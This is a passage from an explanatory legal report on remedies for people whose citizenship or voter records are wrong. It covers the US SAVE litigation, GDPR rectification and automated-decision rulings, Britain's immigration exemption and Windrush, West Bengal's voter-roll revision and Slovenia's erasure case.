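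The judge did not decide the accuracy claims because the other violations were enough to settle the case. But she wrote in a footnote that it was "evident" the agencies had violated the accuracy duties, citing their own warnings about the data. Later courts do not have to follow that remark because she did not base her decision on it.

#### The appeal and the Florida order

The government turned off the new features and asked for permission to use them during its appeal. But DHS had settled an earlier lawsuit by promising Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio that SAVE would accept Social Security numbers and bulk uploads. On 7 July a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to keep that promise, so DHS restored some features for those four states and left them off elsewhere.

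On 4 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one not to suspend the June ruling. The government argued that the confidentiality rule covers only records kept under laws passed since October 1990, while Social Security has issued numbers since 1936. The majority declined to rely on this argument, which the government had first raised after losing. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, and thought the new SAVE probably complied with both the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act.

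#### The Supreme Court's interim order

The Supreme Court suspended the June ruling on 25 September. It relied on section 1373, a 1996 immigration law that bars government bodies and officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. The section also requires DHS to answer states' questions about a person's citizenship. The majority reasoned that Congress would hardly have forbidden officials to withhold this information if other laws still forbade them to share it, so section 1373 probably overrides the privacy laws.

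CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports the vote as 6–3. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a dissent that Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined, read section 1373 more narrowly. She argued that it bars people and agencies from obstructing the exchange, and that a confidentiality statute is neither. The majority called this distinction illusory because someone has to invoke a statute to withhold information. Jackson's reading fits the section's wording closely, but it would leave officials with the conflicting duties that worried the majority.

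Jackson also objected to how the majority compared the harms, writing that it "only looks at one side of the scale", as quoted by Stella in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*. The majority accepted that having to supply further proof was a real enough injury to let the plaintiffs sue, but she wrote that it considered only the harm to the government when deciding whether to suspend the ruling.

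The interim order lasts until the appeals court decides the case and the Supreme Court has dealt with any further petition. If the appeals court upheld the June ruling and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the new features would have to be turned off again. The Supreme Court's docket showed no later ruling as of 29 November 2026.

The order also concerns whether the agencies may share citizenship data, not whether the data are accurate enough for checking voters. If the government wins on sharing, the plaintiffs could still ask the trial court to decide the accuracy claims. The government might reply that section 1373 overrides the duty to check a record before sending it to a state. It would be harder to argue that section 1373 overrides the duty to keep the record accurate, because that duty does not restrict sharing.

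### Who is answerable for a wrong record

The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that SAVE "never asserts that anyone is not a citizen" and that any harm to voters comes from the states. A state decides whether to write to a voter or cancel a registration, and it can do both without SAVE. Under the standard agreement, states should not treat a reply as a federal opinion on anyone's rights. The department also pointed out that the plaintiffs had found only four affected members in Texas after 59.7 million voter checks nationally.

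The first claim does not fit the reply "Lawful Permanent Resident" or the corrections that USCIS sent to five states. One of the Texas letters in the case also told a voter that SAVE records showed she was not a citizen. Texas was responsible for that wording if SAVE had only failed to confirm her citizenship, but it was repeating the federal answer if SAVE had reported that she was a permanent resident.

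DHS's own agreement prescribes the letter asking for proof, which also weakens the argument that states act independently. States decide for themselves whether to cancel a registration when they get no reply, and their practices differ, so they bear more of the responsibility for cancellations.

The four voters were the League members who gave evidence, not a count of everyone affected. Texas's own figure of 578 citizens among the people flagged is a better guide to how many people were affected.

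The government's best argument is that the old version of SAVE would have failed to confirm even more citizens. But states rarely used that version to check voters. Suppose an old system checks 1,000 voters and fails to confirm 50 citizens, while a new one checks a million and fails to confirm 100. The new system is far more accurate, but twice as many citizens get letters. Whether that is justified depends on whether the state would otherwise have demanded documents from everyone.

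Each office involved can say that another is responsible for the error. Social Security says that its citizenship data are accurate for its own programmes but "may not be current" for other uses. According to the trial court, DHS "assumes the accuracy" of those data when it runs SAVE. Texas relied on SAVE's results, and Denton County's administrator removed voters because the state's instructions required it.

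It seems fairest to hold each office responsible for the part it controls. Social Security should correct a code once it has seen proof. DHS knew the codes' weaknesses when it chose to use them for a purpose they were not collected for, so it should be responsible for how well the search works and for telling states when a result changes. The state is responsible for its instructions and deadlines, and the county is responsible for reviewing the evidence it already has.

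In *Dickson v. Office of Personnel Management* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that people can seek damages from the agency that kept an inaccurate record even if a different agency made the decision. A voter could use that reasoning against the Social Security Administration or DHS, but would still have to prove that the agency acted wilfully and that they lost money. The government could also argue that a state's decision does not count.

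A voter can sue state and local officials under section 1983, a civil rights law from 1871. A court can order the officials to restore the registration, and courts have long allowed damages for a wrongly denied vote. But the state is immune from paying damages, and individual officials usually are too unless they broke clearly established law. A county has no such immunity, but it is liable only for its own policies and can argue that it was carrying out the state's. A citizen who misses an election because of a stale code may therefore get the registration restored and the code corrected but receive no damages for the lost vote.

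## What a wrongly flagged person can do in Europe, Britain and India

Unlike the American Privacy Act, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people of any nationality demand that a government correct a wrong record, and claim compensation for distress as well as lost money. Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its interior ministry can withhold some of these rights in immigration matters. In India, flagged voters in West Bengal have depended mainly on election law and a series of Supreme Court orders.

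### Using the GDPR rights in order

Suppose a benefits office in an EU country stops a woman's payments because a national register still lists her as a foreigner after she has naturalised there. She should appeal against the decision at once, because a data protection request does not normally extend the appeal deadline. She can use the GDPR at the same time to have the register corrected.

Her claim rests on the accuracy principle in Article 5. An organisation must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Accuracy depends on what the data is used for, so an entry showing that she was a foreigner in 2005 is accurate as a historical record but inaccurate if it is used to determine whether she is a citizen now.

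Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to any available information about where the office got it. She can also ask who has received it. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that people can normally insist on the names of the actual recipients. The office has one month to answer, or three if the request is complicated, and usually cannot charge a fee.

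She then asks for rectification under Article 16 and encloses her naturalisation certificate. The same article covers incomplete data, so someone whose citizenship field is blank could ask to have it filled in.

While the office checks her claim, Article 18 lets her restrict the use of the disputed entry. The office may store the entry but generally may not act on it, with exceptions for legal claims and important public interests. This resembles the E-Verify rule that protects workers' jobs while they contest a mismatch. The restriction does not restart payments that have already stopped, so she still needs the appeal.

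Once the office corrects the entry, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The notice alone does not require a recipient to reverse its earlier decision, but the recipient has its own duty to keep its data accurate.

If the office refuses, she can complain to the national data protection authority for free, or sue. In another 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that distress does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated. She would still have to prove that she suffered some harm, and awards for distress alone are often small.

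### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed when a contract requires them, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having one body calculate a score and another formally make the decision.

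In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the CJEU considered whether a company that calculates a score makes an automated decision when another company acts on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details and argued that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no useful remedy, since the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

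DHS similarly argues that states decide what to do with SAVE's replies. Under *SCHUFA*, a European agency that runs a central check could be responsible for a result that local offices nearly always follow. But that case concerned a probability score and a private contract, so a court might treat a simple lookup in a public register differently.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them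 to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

This kind of explanation would be particularly useful to someone with an outdated record. If the benefits office had to say, "You would not have been selected if the register had listed you as a citizen", the woman would know which entry to correct.

This right to an explanation is clearest for decisions covered by Article 22, so an official's genuine involvement can weaken it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by covering decisions that a person makes using the output of most listed high-risk AI systems. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 will probably have little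 practical use until December 2027, because the high-risk rules have been postponed until then. It will not cover a lookup that falls outside the definition of AI.

### Correcting a public register

The third ruling, *Deldits*, concerns a government record. VP, an Iranian, received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of a transgender identity. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), medical certificates stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum register listed VP as female. VP later asked for a correction, and the authority refused to make it without proof of surgery.

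The CJEU held that the Hungarian authority had to correct the gender entry if it was inaccurate. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules on right of rectification of gender identity*, the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery. The Court accepted that states may restrict rectification to keep public registers reliable and consistent, but Article 23 of the GDPR requires any restriction to be a necessary and proportionate legislative measure. Hungary's demand for surgery did not meet this requirement because it was only an administrative practice.

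A naturalised citizen could use the same reasoning against an office that insists on one certificate when other documents already prove the same fact. Her case would be somewhat weaker than VP's, because demanding a certificate does not interfere with a person's body as demanding surgery does. National courts may also read the ruling narrowly. EU Law Analysis (2026) reports that Hungary's Supreme Court rejected a later claim by a woman who relied on *Deldits* to have her recorded sex changed to match her lived gender.

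### Whether rectification reaches a trained model

European data protection authorities agree that a person can have both the data fed into a system and the resulting score corrected. They expressly recognised this right in their 2018 joint guidelines on automated decisions, but they disagree about whether it extends to a model trained on the wrong data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, so people's data rights apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded more cautiously that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that its status depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority might order it to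 delete part of the training data or even the whole model.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has said that a developer may have to retrain a model that contains personal data. If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL says that filtering the model's answers may be enough. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office points out that some simpler models keep training examples by design, so a correction could require retraining.

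The three CJEU rulings leave the question open. For an ordinary scoring model, the Hamburg argument seems fairly strong, because a weight learned from thousands of people is hard to describe as data about one of them. Even if a wrongly flagged person defeated that argument, it would not help her much, because correcting one person's label hardly changes her score, as in the earlier example of 1,000 voters. Technical unlearning has the same limit.

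A complaint to a data protection authority about the whole training set could achieve more than a request to correct one person's record. The authority can investigate how many of the labels are wrong and order the organisation to stop using the model until it has fixed them. The Dutch authority's investigation of the childcare benefits model covered more than a single parent's correction request could have.

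### Britain's 2025 rules and the immigration exemption

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR. Organisations previously needed a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent to make a significant decision entirely by computer. Since February 2026, they can generally do so on other legal grounds too, but they must inform the person and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

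The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Nationality doesn't count as especially sensitive, so a system could reject an application under the looser rules because of an outdated nationality entry. The government wanted to make routine decisions easier to automate, and faster approvals would help many people. But the safeguards mostly help after the decision, so someone who loses a benefit may have to go without it until a person reviews the case.

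The immigration exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018 can make an error harder to find. It lets the Home Office refuse a person's request to see, restrict or erase their data if agreeing would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. The exemption has reasonable uses, since someone who learned from their file that officers planned to detain them could disappear.

The exemption does not cover rectification, so an immigrant whose online status shows another person's photograph, as happened after the Home Office merged people's records, can still demand a correction. But the Home Office may refuse to show them the file they would need to find out how the mistake happened and what else is wrong.

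English courts found the exemption unlawful in 2021 and again in 2023 because it lacked adequate safeguards. Since March 2024 the Home Office has had to consider each case separately, weigh the risk to the person, record its reasons and normally tell the person that it has used the exemption.

### Windrush

The Windrush scandal affected people who had the right to live in Britain but no record to prove it. It is named after the *Empire Windrush*, a ship that brought Caribbean migrants to England in 1948. The Immigration Act 1971 let Commonwealth citizens who had settled in Britain by 1 January 1973 stay permanently. The government did not give all of them documents or keep a list of who they were.

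This caused few problems until employers, landlords, banks and hospitals had to check people's immigration status, mostly under rules the government tightened from 2012. Some people who had arrived as children lost jobs, homes or medical care. Others could not return from a holiday.

The Home Office often expected people to document every year they had lived in Britain. Some reported that officials wanted as many as four documents for each year, or 160 for somebody who had arrived 40 years earlier. In 2010 the ministry had destroyed landing cards that recorded some of the arrivals. It said the cards were of little use because they could not prove continuous residence. That is true, but an arrival date could have mattered a great deal to a person with no other evidence from the 1960s.

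Tax and social security offices often had evidence of where these people had worked. The government set up a team to help people find such evidence in official files only after the scandal became public in April 2018, when the harm had gone on for years. Texas could have used the same remedy before writing to its flagged voters.

The Home Office reviewed about 11,800 cases of Caribbean people it had detained or removed since 2002 and found 164 who might have lived in Britain since before 1973. There were also errors in the automated side of the policy. The immigration inspectorate examined 169 cases in which banks had refused someone an account because of a Home Office list, and found that about a tenth of those people should not have been on the list.

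A compensation scheme opened in April 2019. It covers losses such as earnings and housing, as well as the effect on a person's life, for which awards have been at least £10,000 since December 2020. By late 2025 it had paid out more than £100 million, but it was slow to reach people. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found that by September 2021 only 5.8 per cent of the 15,000 people originally thought to be eligible had received a payment, and 23 had died without one. The original estimate may have been too high, in which case the true percentage would be higher. In October 2025 ministers announced advance payments and compensation for lost pension savings.

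The scheme is far more generous than the US Privacy Act, but applicants again had to document what had happened to them. Someone who lost a cash-in-hand job or a private tenancy in 2013 may have no papers to prove it.

### What India's Supreme Court ordered in West Bengal

The Election Commission's software flagged about 13.6 million voters in West Bengal, mostly because their family details did not match an old electoral roll. The Supreme Court let the process continue but changed its procedure several times along the way.

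The first of these orders, the Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu Versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), issued on 19 January 2026, directed officials to display the names of flagged voters in village council, block and ward offices. Voters who had not yet responded got ten more days from the date of display to do so. They could submit documents locally, send a representative with a signed or thumb-marked letter, and put their case in person. The official could certify that the documents had arrived, which protects a voter if the office later loses them.

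A public list can reach people who never received a letter, but it helps them only if it gives the reason for the flag. A lawyer for the state government told the Court on 4 February that the reasons column contained only cryptic codes, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice on Mamata Banerjee's plea* (2026). He said hearings were still pending for about 6.3 million people with four days left. A code would probably also fail the European test in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*.

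On 9 February the Supreme Court of India gave officials at least another week. It clarified that the local registration officers, not the Commission's observers, had to make the final decisions, and that these officers had to consider a voter's written objections even if the voter did not attend a hearing. A labourer working in another state could therefore have his documents considered without travelling home.

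The process then stalled because the Commission and the state government disagreed about whether the officers the state had supplied were senior enough. On 20 February, the Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between the two and asked the Calcutta High Court to assign serving and retired judges to decide the remaining claims. It expected the work to take a week or ten days.

About 900 judges took part, according to Bar and Bench, and they took until early April to decide some 6 million cases. That is roughly 6,700 cases each in about six weeks. A judge working ten hours every day would have had less than four minutes per case. Using judges made the decisions more independent, but they did not have enough time to compare a family's documents carefully.

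#### Appeals and the April election

On 10 March the Supreme Court of India arranged for appeals to go to tribunals of former judges, at the Commission's expense. Nineteen tribunals were due to start on 13 April, ten days before the first day of voting in the state election. More than 3.4 million appeals were already pending, from removed voters and from people who objected to names on the roll.

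That same day the Supreme Court of India ruled that a pending appeal did not entitle a removed person to vote. People who won their appeals by 21 April could vote on 23 April, and those who won by 27 April could vote on 29 April. To decide every appeal by the later deadline, each tribunal would have had to handle almost 13,000 a day.

The Court gave two main reasons. First, a judicial officer had examined each case, so earlier presence on the roll no longer created a presumption of eligibility. Second, if an appeal were enough to let removed people vote, objectors could argue that their own appeals should stop others from voting.

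The two kinds of appeal are less alike than the second reason implies. The Court could have let both groups vote, on the ground that wrongly denying someone a vote is worse than leaving a disputed name on the roll for one more election. Some ineligible votes, possibly many, would then have been counted. Provisional ballots could have avoided this, but India votes by machine, and holding back perhaps two million paper ballots could have left close contests undecided for months.

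After the election, a removed voter had little chance of changing the result. Justice Joymalya Bagchi remarked that the Court could not interfere unless an "enormous" number of voters had been excluded, and suggested comparing that number with the winning margin (Roy, 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). Because this test protects the election's outcome, it does not protect an individual's right to take part.

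#### What the 47 per cent rejection rate counts

According to Roy, the Commission's lawyer said at the 13 April hearing that judicial officers had rejected 47 per cent of cases. That is a share of the roughly 6 million disputed cases that reached those officers, not of all flagged voters. Voters whose cases were rejected came off the roll.

The Commission's own data show a slightly lower rate of 45 per cent, with 2.716 million removals among 6.006 million cases, according to ThePrint. LiveLaw's *West Bengal SIR & Judges' Gherao* (2026) reports that a lawyer challenging the process had cited the same rate a week earlier, using data on 4.4 million cases. The 47 per cent figure came without a breakdown, so it may have been a partial count or an approximation.

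| The 2.716 million removals as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| Cases decided by judicial officers (6.006 million) | 45% |
| Voters flagged for logical discrepancies (13.6 million) | 20% |
| The electorate before the revision (76.6 million) | 3.5% |

These shares do not measure how many people were ineligible, let alone how many were foreigners. Local officials had already cleared the easier cases, so a high rejection rate among the rest is not surprising. Differences between districts are harder to explain. The Wire's *Nearly 89 Lakh Names Removed* reports that judicial officers removed 78 per cent of the voters whose cases they decided in Nadia and 70 per cent in Hooghly. The cases may have differed, or the officers may have applied different standards. Detailed written reasons could show which, but *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals* (Jain, 2026)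 reports that some removed voters told the Supreme Court in October that they had received neither a notice nor an order giving reasons.

An appeal is also weaker when the reasons for the decision are missing. A voter who does not know whether the problem was her father's surname or her own age cannot tell which document to bring. The Supreme Court had told the tribunals to review the judicial officers' reasons and share them with the parties.

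#### The backlog after the election

By September the tribunals had decided 102,231 of 3,820,683 appeals, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). That is about 20,000 a month since April. The number filed by removed voters is disputed. A lawyer told the Court in August that it was about 700,000, according to the Supreme Court Observer. In November the Court heard that it was 2.2 million, Bar and Bench reports. If the later figure is right, removed voters' appeals equal about four-fifths of the judicial officers' removals.

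At 20,000 a month, 2.2 million appeals would take more than nine years. The Supreme Court has said the tribunals should finish before the 2029 parliamentary election, according to Bar and Bench. They would have to work nearly four times as fast to meet that deadline for removed voters alone.

On 23 November the Court ordered the tribunals to hear removed voters' appeals first and to postpone appeals against people still on the roll. It also asked for more tribunals and for voters in Kolkata to get priority before the city's municipal election. The order treats removed voters' appeals as more urgent, which the April ruling did not. A removed voter in Kolkata has good reason to ask for an early hearing and cite the election date.

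#### What else a removed voter can lose

On 27 May, in a case about the state of Bihar, the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's power to carry out these revisions. It left the legality of West Bengal's logical discrepancies for a separate case. Bhattacharya and Devadasan, writing in the Indian Express, explain that removal from the roll is not a finding that someone is a foreigner. But if the Commission doubts a person's citizenship, it must refer the question to the central government, which should decide before the next election in that person's constituency.

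India Today NE's *Supreme Court upholds electoral roll revision exercise* reports that the Court ordered the Commission to send details of people excluded in Bihar to the citizenship authorities within four weeks, and to restore to the roll anyone those authorities found to be a citizen. A referral could correct a mistake, but it could also turn a spelling problem into a citizenship case. In the north-eastern state of Assam, officials marked several hundred thousand people as doubtful voters during a revision in 1997. Bhattacharya and Devadasan note that many of those cases remain undecided, and that those affected have had trouble getting ration cards and bank accounts.

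In West Bengal, people removed from the electoral roll also lose subsidised food under a state order described in The Reporters' Collective's *Infiltrators West Bengal CM never found*. The order doesn't require officials to establish that any of them is a foreigner. The Supreme Court told people to take complaints about food benefits to the Calcutta High Court, according to Bar and Bench. A family may therefore need one case to recover a vote and another to recover its rations. India's 2023 data protection law offers little help because its right to correction mainly covers data that people have consented to share.

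### Small discrepancies and the Rahim Ali case

The best Indian precedent for someone with a misspelt name is *Rahim Ali v. State of Assam*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. The police began inquiring into Rahim Ali's nationality in 2004. A tribunal declared him a foreigner in 2012 after he failed to produce his documents, a failure he attributed to illness. The Supreme Court later sent the case back, and the tribunal again ruled against him because names and dates differed between his documents.

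The Supreme Court declared him an Indian citizen. It reasoned that small differences in spelling and dates are common in Indian records, especially when clerks write names in both a regional language and English, and that such differences did not make his documents false. The law places the burden of proving citizenship on the person accused of being a foreigner, but the Court held that the authorities must have some material to support their suspicion, and share it with that person, before they can demand proof.

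The ruling concerns foreigners' tribunals, not voter rolls, so it does not automatically restore anyone to the rolls in West Bengal. A removed voter can still use its reasoning about spelling in an appeal. But some discrepancies do reveal that a person has claimed a stranger as a parent, so a tribunal has to consider whether the other details, such as the village, the mother's name and the ages, fit together.

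Rahim Ali won his case 12 years after the tribunal first declared him a foreigner. A precedent can shorten later cases only if the officials who make the first decision apply it.

### Remedies before and after the harm

The table compares the protection a person has before a wrong decision takes effect with the remedies available afterwards.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Limits on using disputed data and on fully automated decisions | Correction, notice to recipients, compensation including distress |
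| Britain | Weaker limits on automated decisions, and possible refusal of access in immigration matters | Human review, correction, compensation, and a special scheme for Windrush |
| West Bengal | Published names, time to submit documents, a decision by a judicial officer | Appeal to former judges, but no vote while it is pending |
| United States (voters) | Varies by state, with 30 days to reply in Texas | Immediate reinstatement in Texas with proof, but damages are hard to obtain |

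Europe has the most complete set of formal rights, but most of them help only people who know that a record about them is wrong. The European Court of Human Rights' 2012 judgment in *Kurić v. Slovenia* shows what can happen when nobody tells them.

When Slovenia left Yugoslavia in 1991, it gave residents from the other Yugoslav republics six months to apply for Slovenian citizenship. About 170,000 people did. On 26 February 1992 the authorities deleted 25,671 others from the register of permanent residents without notifying them. Many found out only when they tried to renew a document. Because so many offices relied on the same register, people lost jobs, homes and pension rights. Some had to leave the country.

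The authorities had not warned these people that if they missed the deadline to apply for the new nationality, they would also lose their existing right to live there. The government could point out that they had been given a chance to apply, but a person who ignored that offer might still have replied to a letter warning that they could lose their right to stay.

Slovenia's Constitutional Court found the deletions unlawful in 1999 and again in 2003, yet many people still had no status years later. The European Court of Human Rights found that Slovenia had violated the rights to private and family life, to an effective remedy and to freedom from discrimination. It awarded six applicants €20,000 each for distress and told Slovenia to set up a compensation scheme for the others. Under the scheme that followed, a person could claim €50 for each month of erasure without going to court, so someone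 off the register for 18 years would receive €10,800.
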